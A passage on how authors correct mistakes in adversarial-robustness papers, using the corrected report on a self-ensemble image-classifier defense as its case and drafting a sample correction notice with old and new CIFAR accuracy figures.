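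Much less is known about how often authors correct their mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues describe peer-reviewed evidence on critiques after publication as scarce. The robustness cases can't be used to estimate a rate either, since they are few and became known because someone pursued them. Simple mistakes are often easy to correct. Bianchi and colleagues found that their checker could propose a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. Correcting a wrong robust accuracy takes more work because someone has to repair the attack and run it again.

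### What a correction notice should contain

Readers who used the old result need to know what caused the error, which table rows it affected, what the old and new numbers are, and which conclusions still hold. The corrected self-ensemble report covers the cause and the surviving conclusions well. Zhang and colleagues disclose the bug at the top of the first page, explain it in the discussion, and soften their claim from "almost no robustness" to "only very small robustness".

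The corrected version doesn't print the old numbers beside the new ones or list the affected rows, so the status of one result is unclear. The first version had a row for a fine-tuning stage, with 12.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the corrected table omits it. If that result had stayed within the budget, it would be a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than the corrected best of 13.6%. The description of the bug suggests that it was over budget too, but readers have to infer this.

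A fuller notice could have looked like this:

```
CORRECTION to version 1 (November 2024), formerly titled
"Gradient Masking All-at-Once: Ensemble Everything Everywhere Is Not Robust"

Cause:      Each attack stage measured its 8/255 limit from the previous
            stage's output. Total changes could reach 160/255.
Removed:    The rows "finetune" and "restarts".
Unchanged:  The rows "AutoAttack", "PGD", "transfer" and "EoT".
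Best attack, old and new accuracy:
            CIFAR-10     3.5%  ->  10.9%
            CIFAR-100    0.3%  ->  13.6%
            The new attacks also use other settings, so the difference
            is not the effect of the bug alone.
Withdrawn:  "The defense is not robust." "Accuracy is below random chance."
Stands:     The defense masks its gradients, and its published robustness
            is much too high.
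Found by:   Stanislav Fort
```

Including the old title in the correction helps people who search for that title find it. With a list of unchanged rows, anyone who has cited one of them can keep the citation without checking the code. The same text should go into the code repository, where people who reuse the attack are more likely to see it than in the paper.
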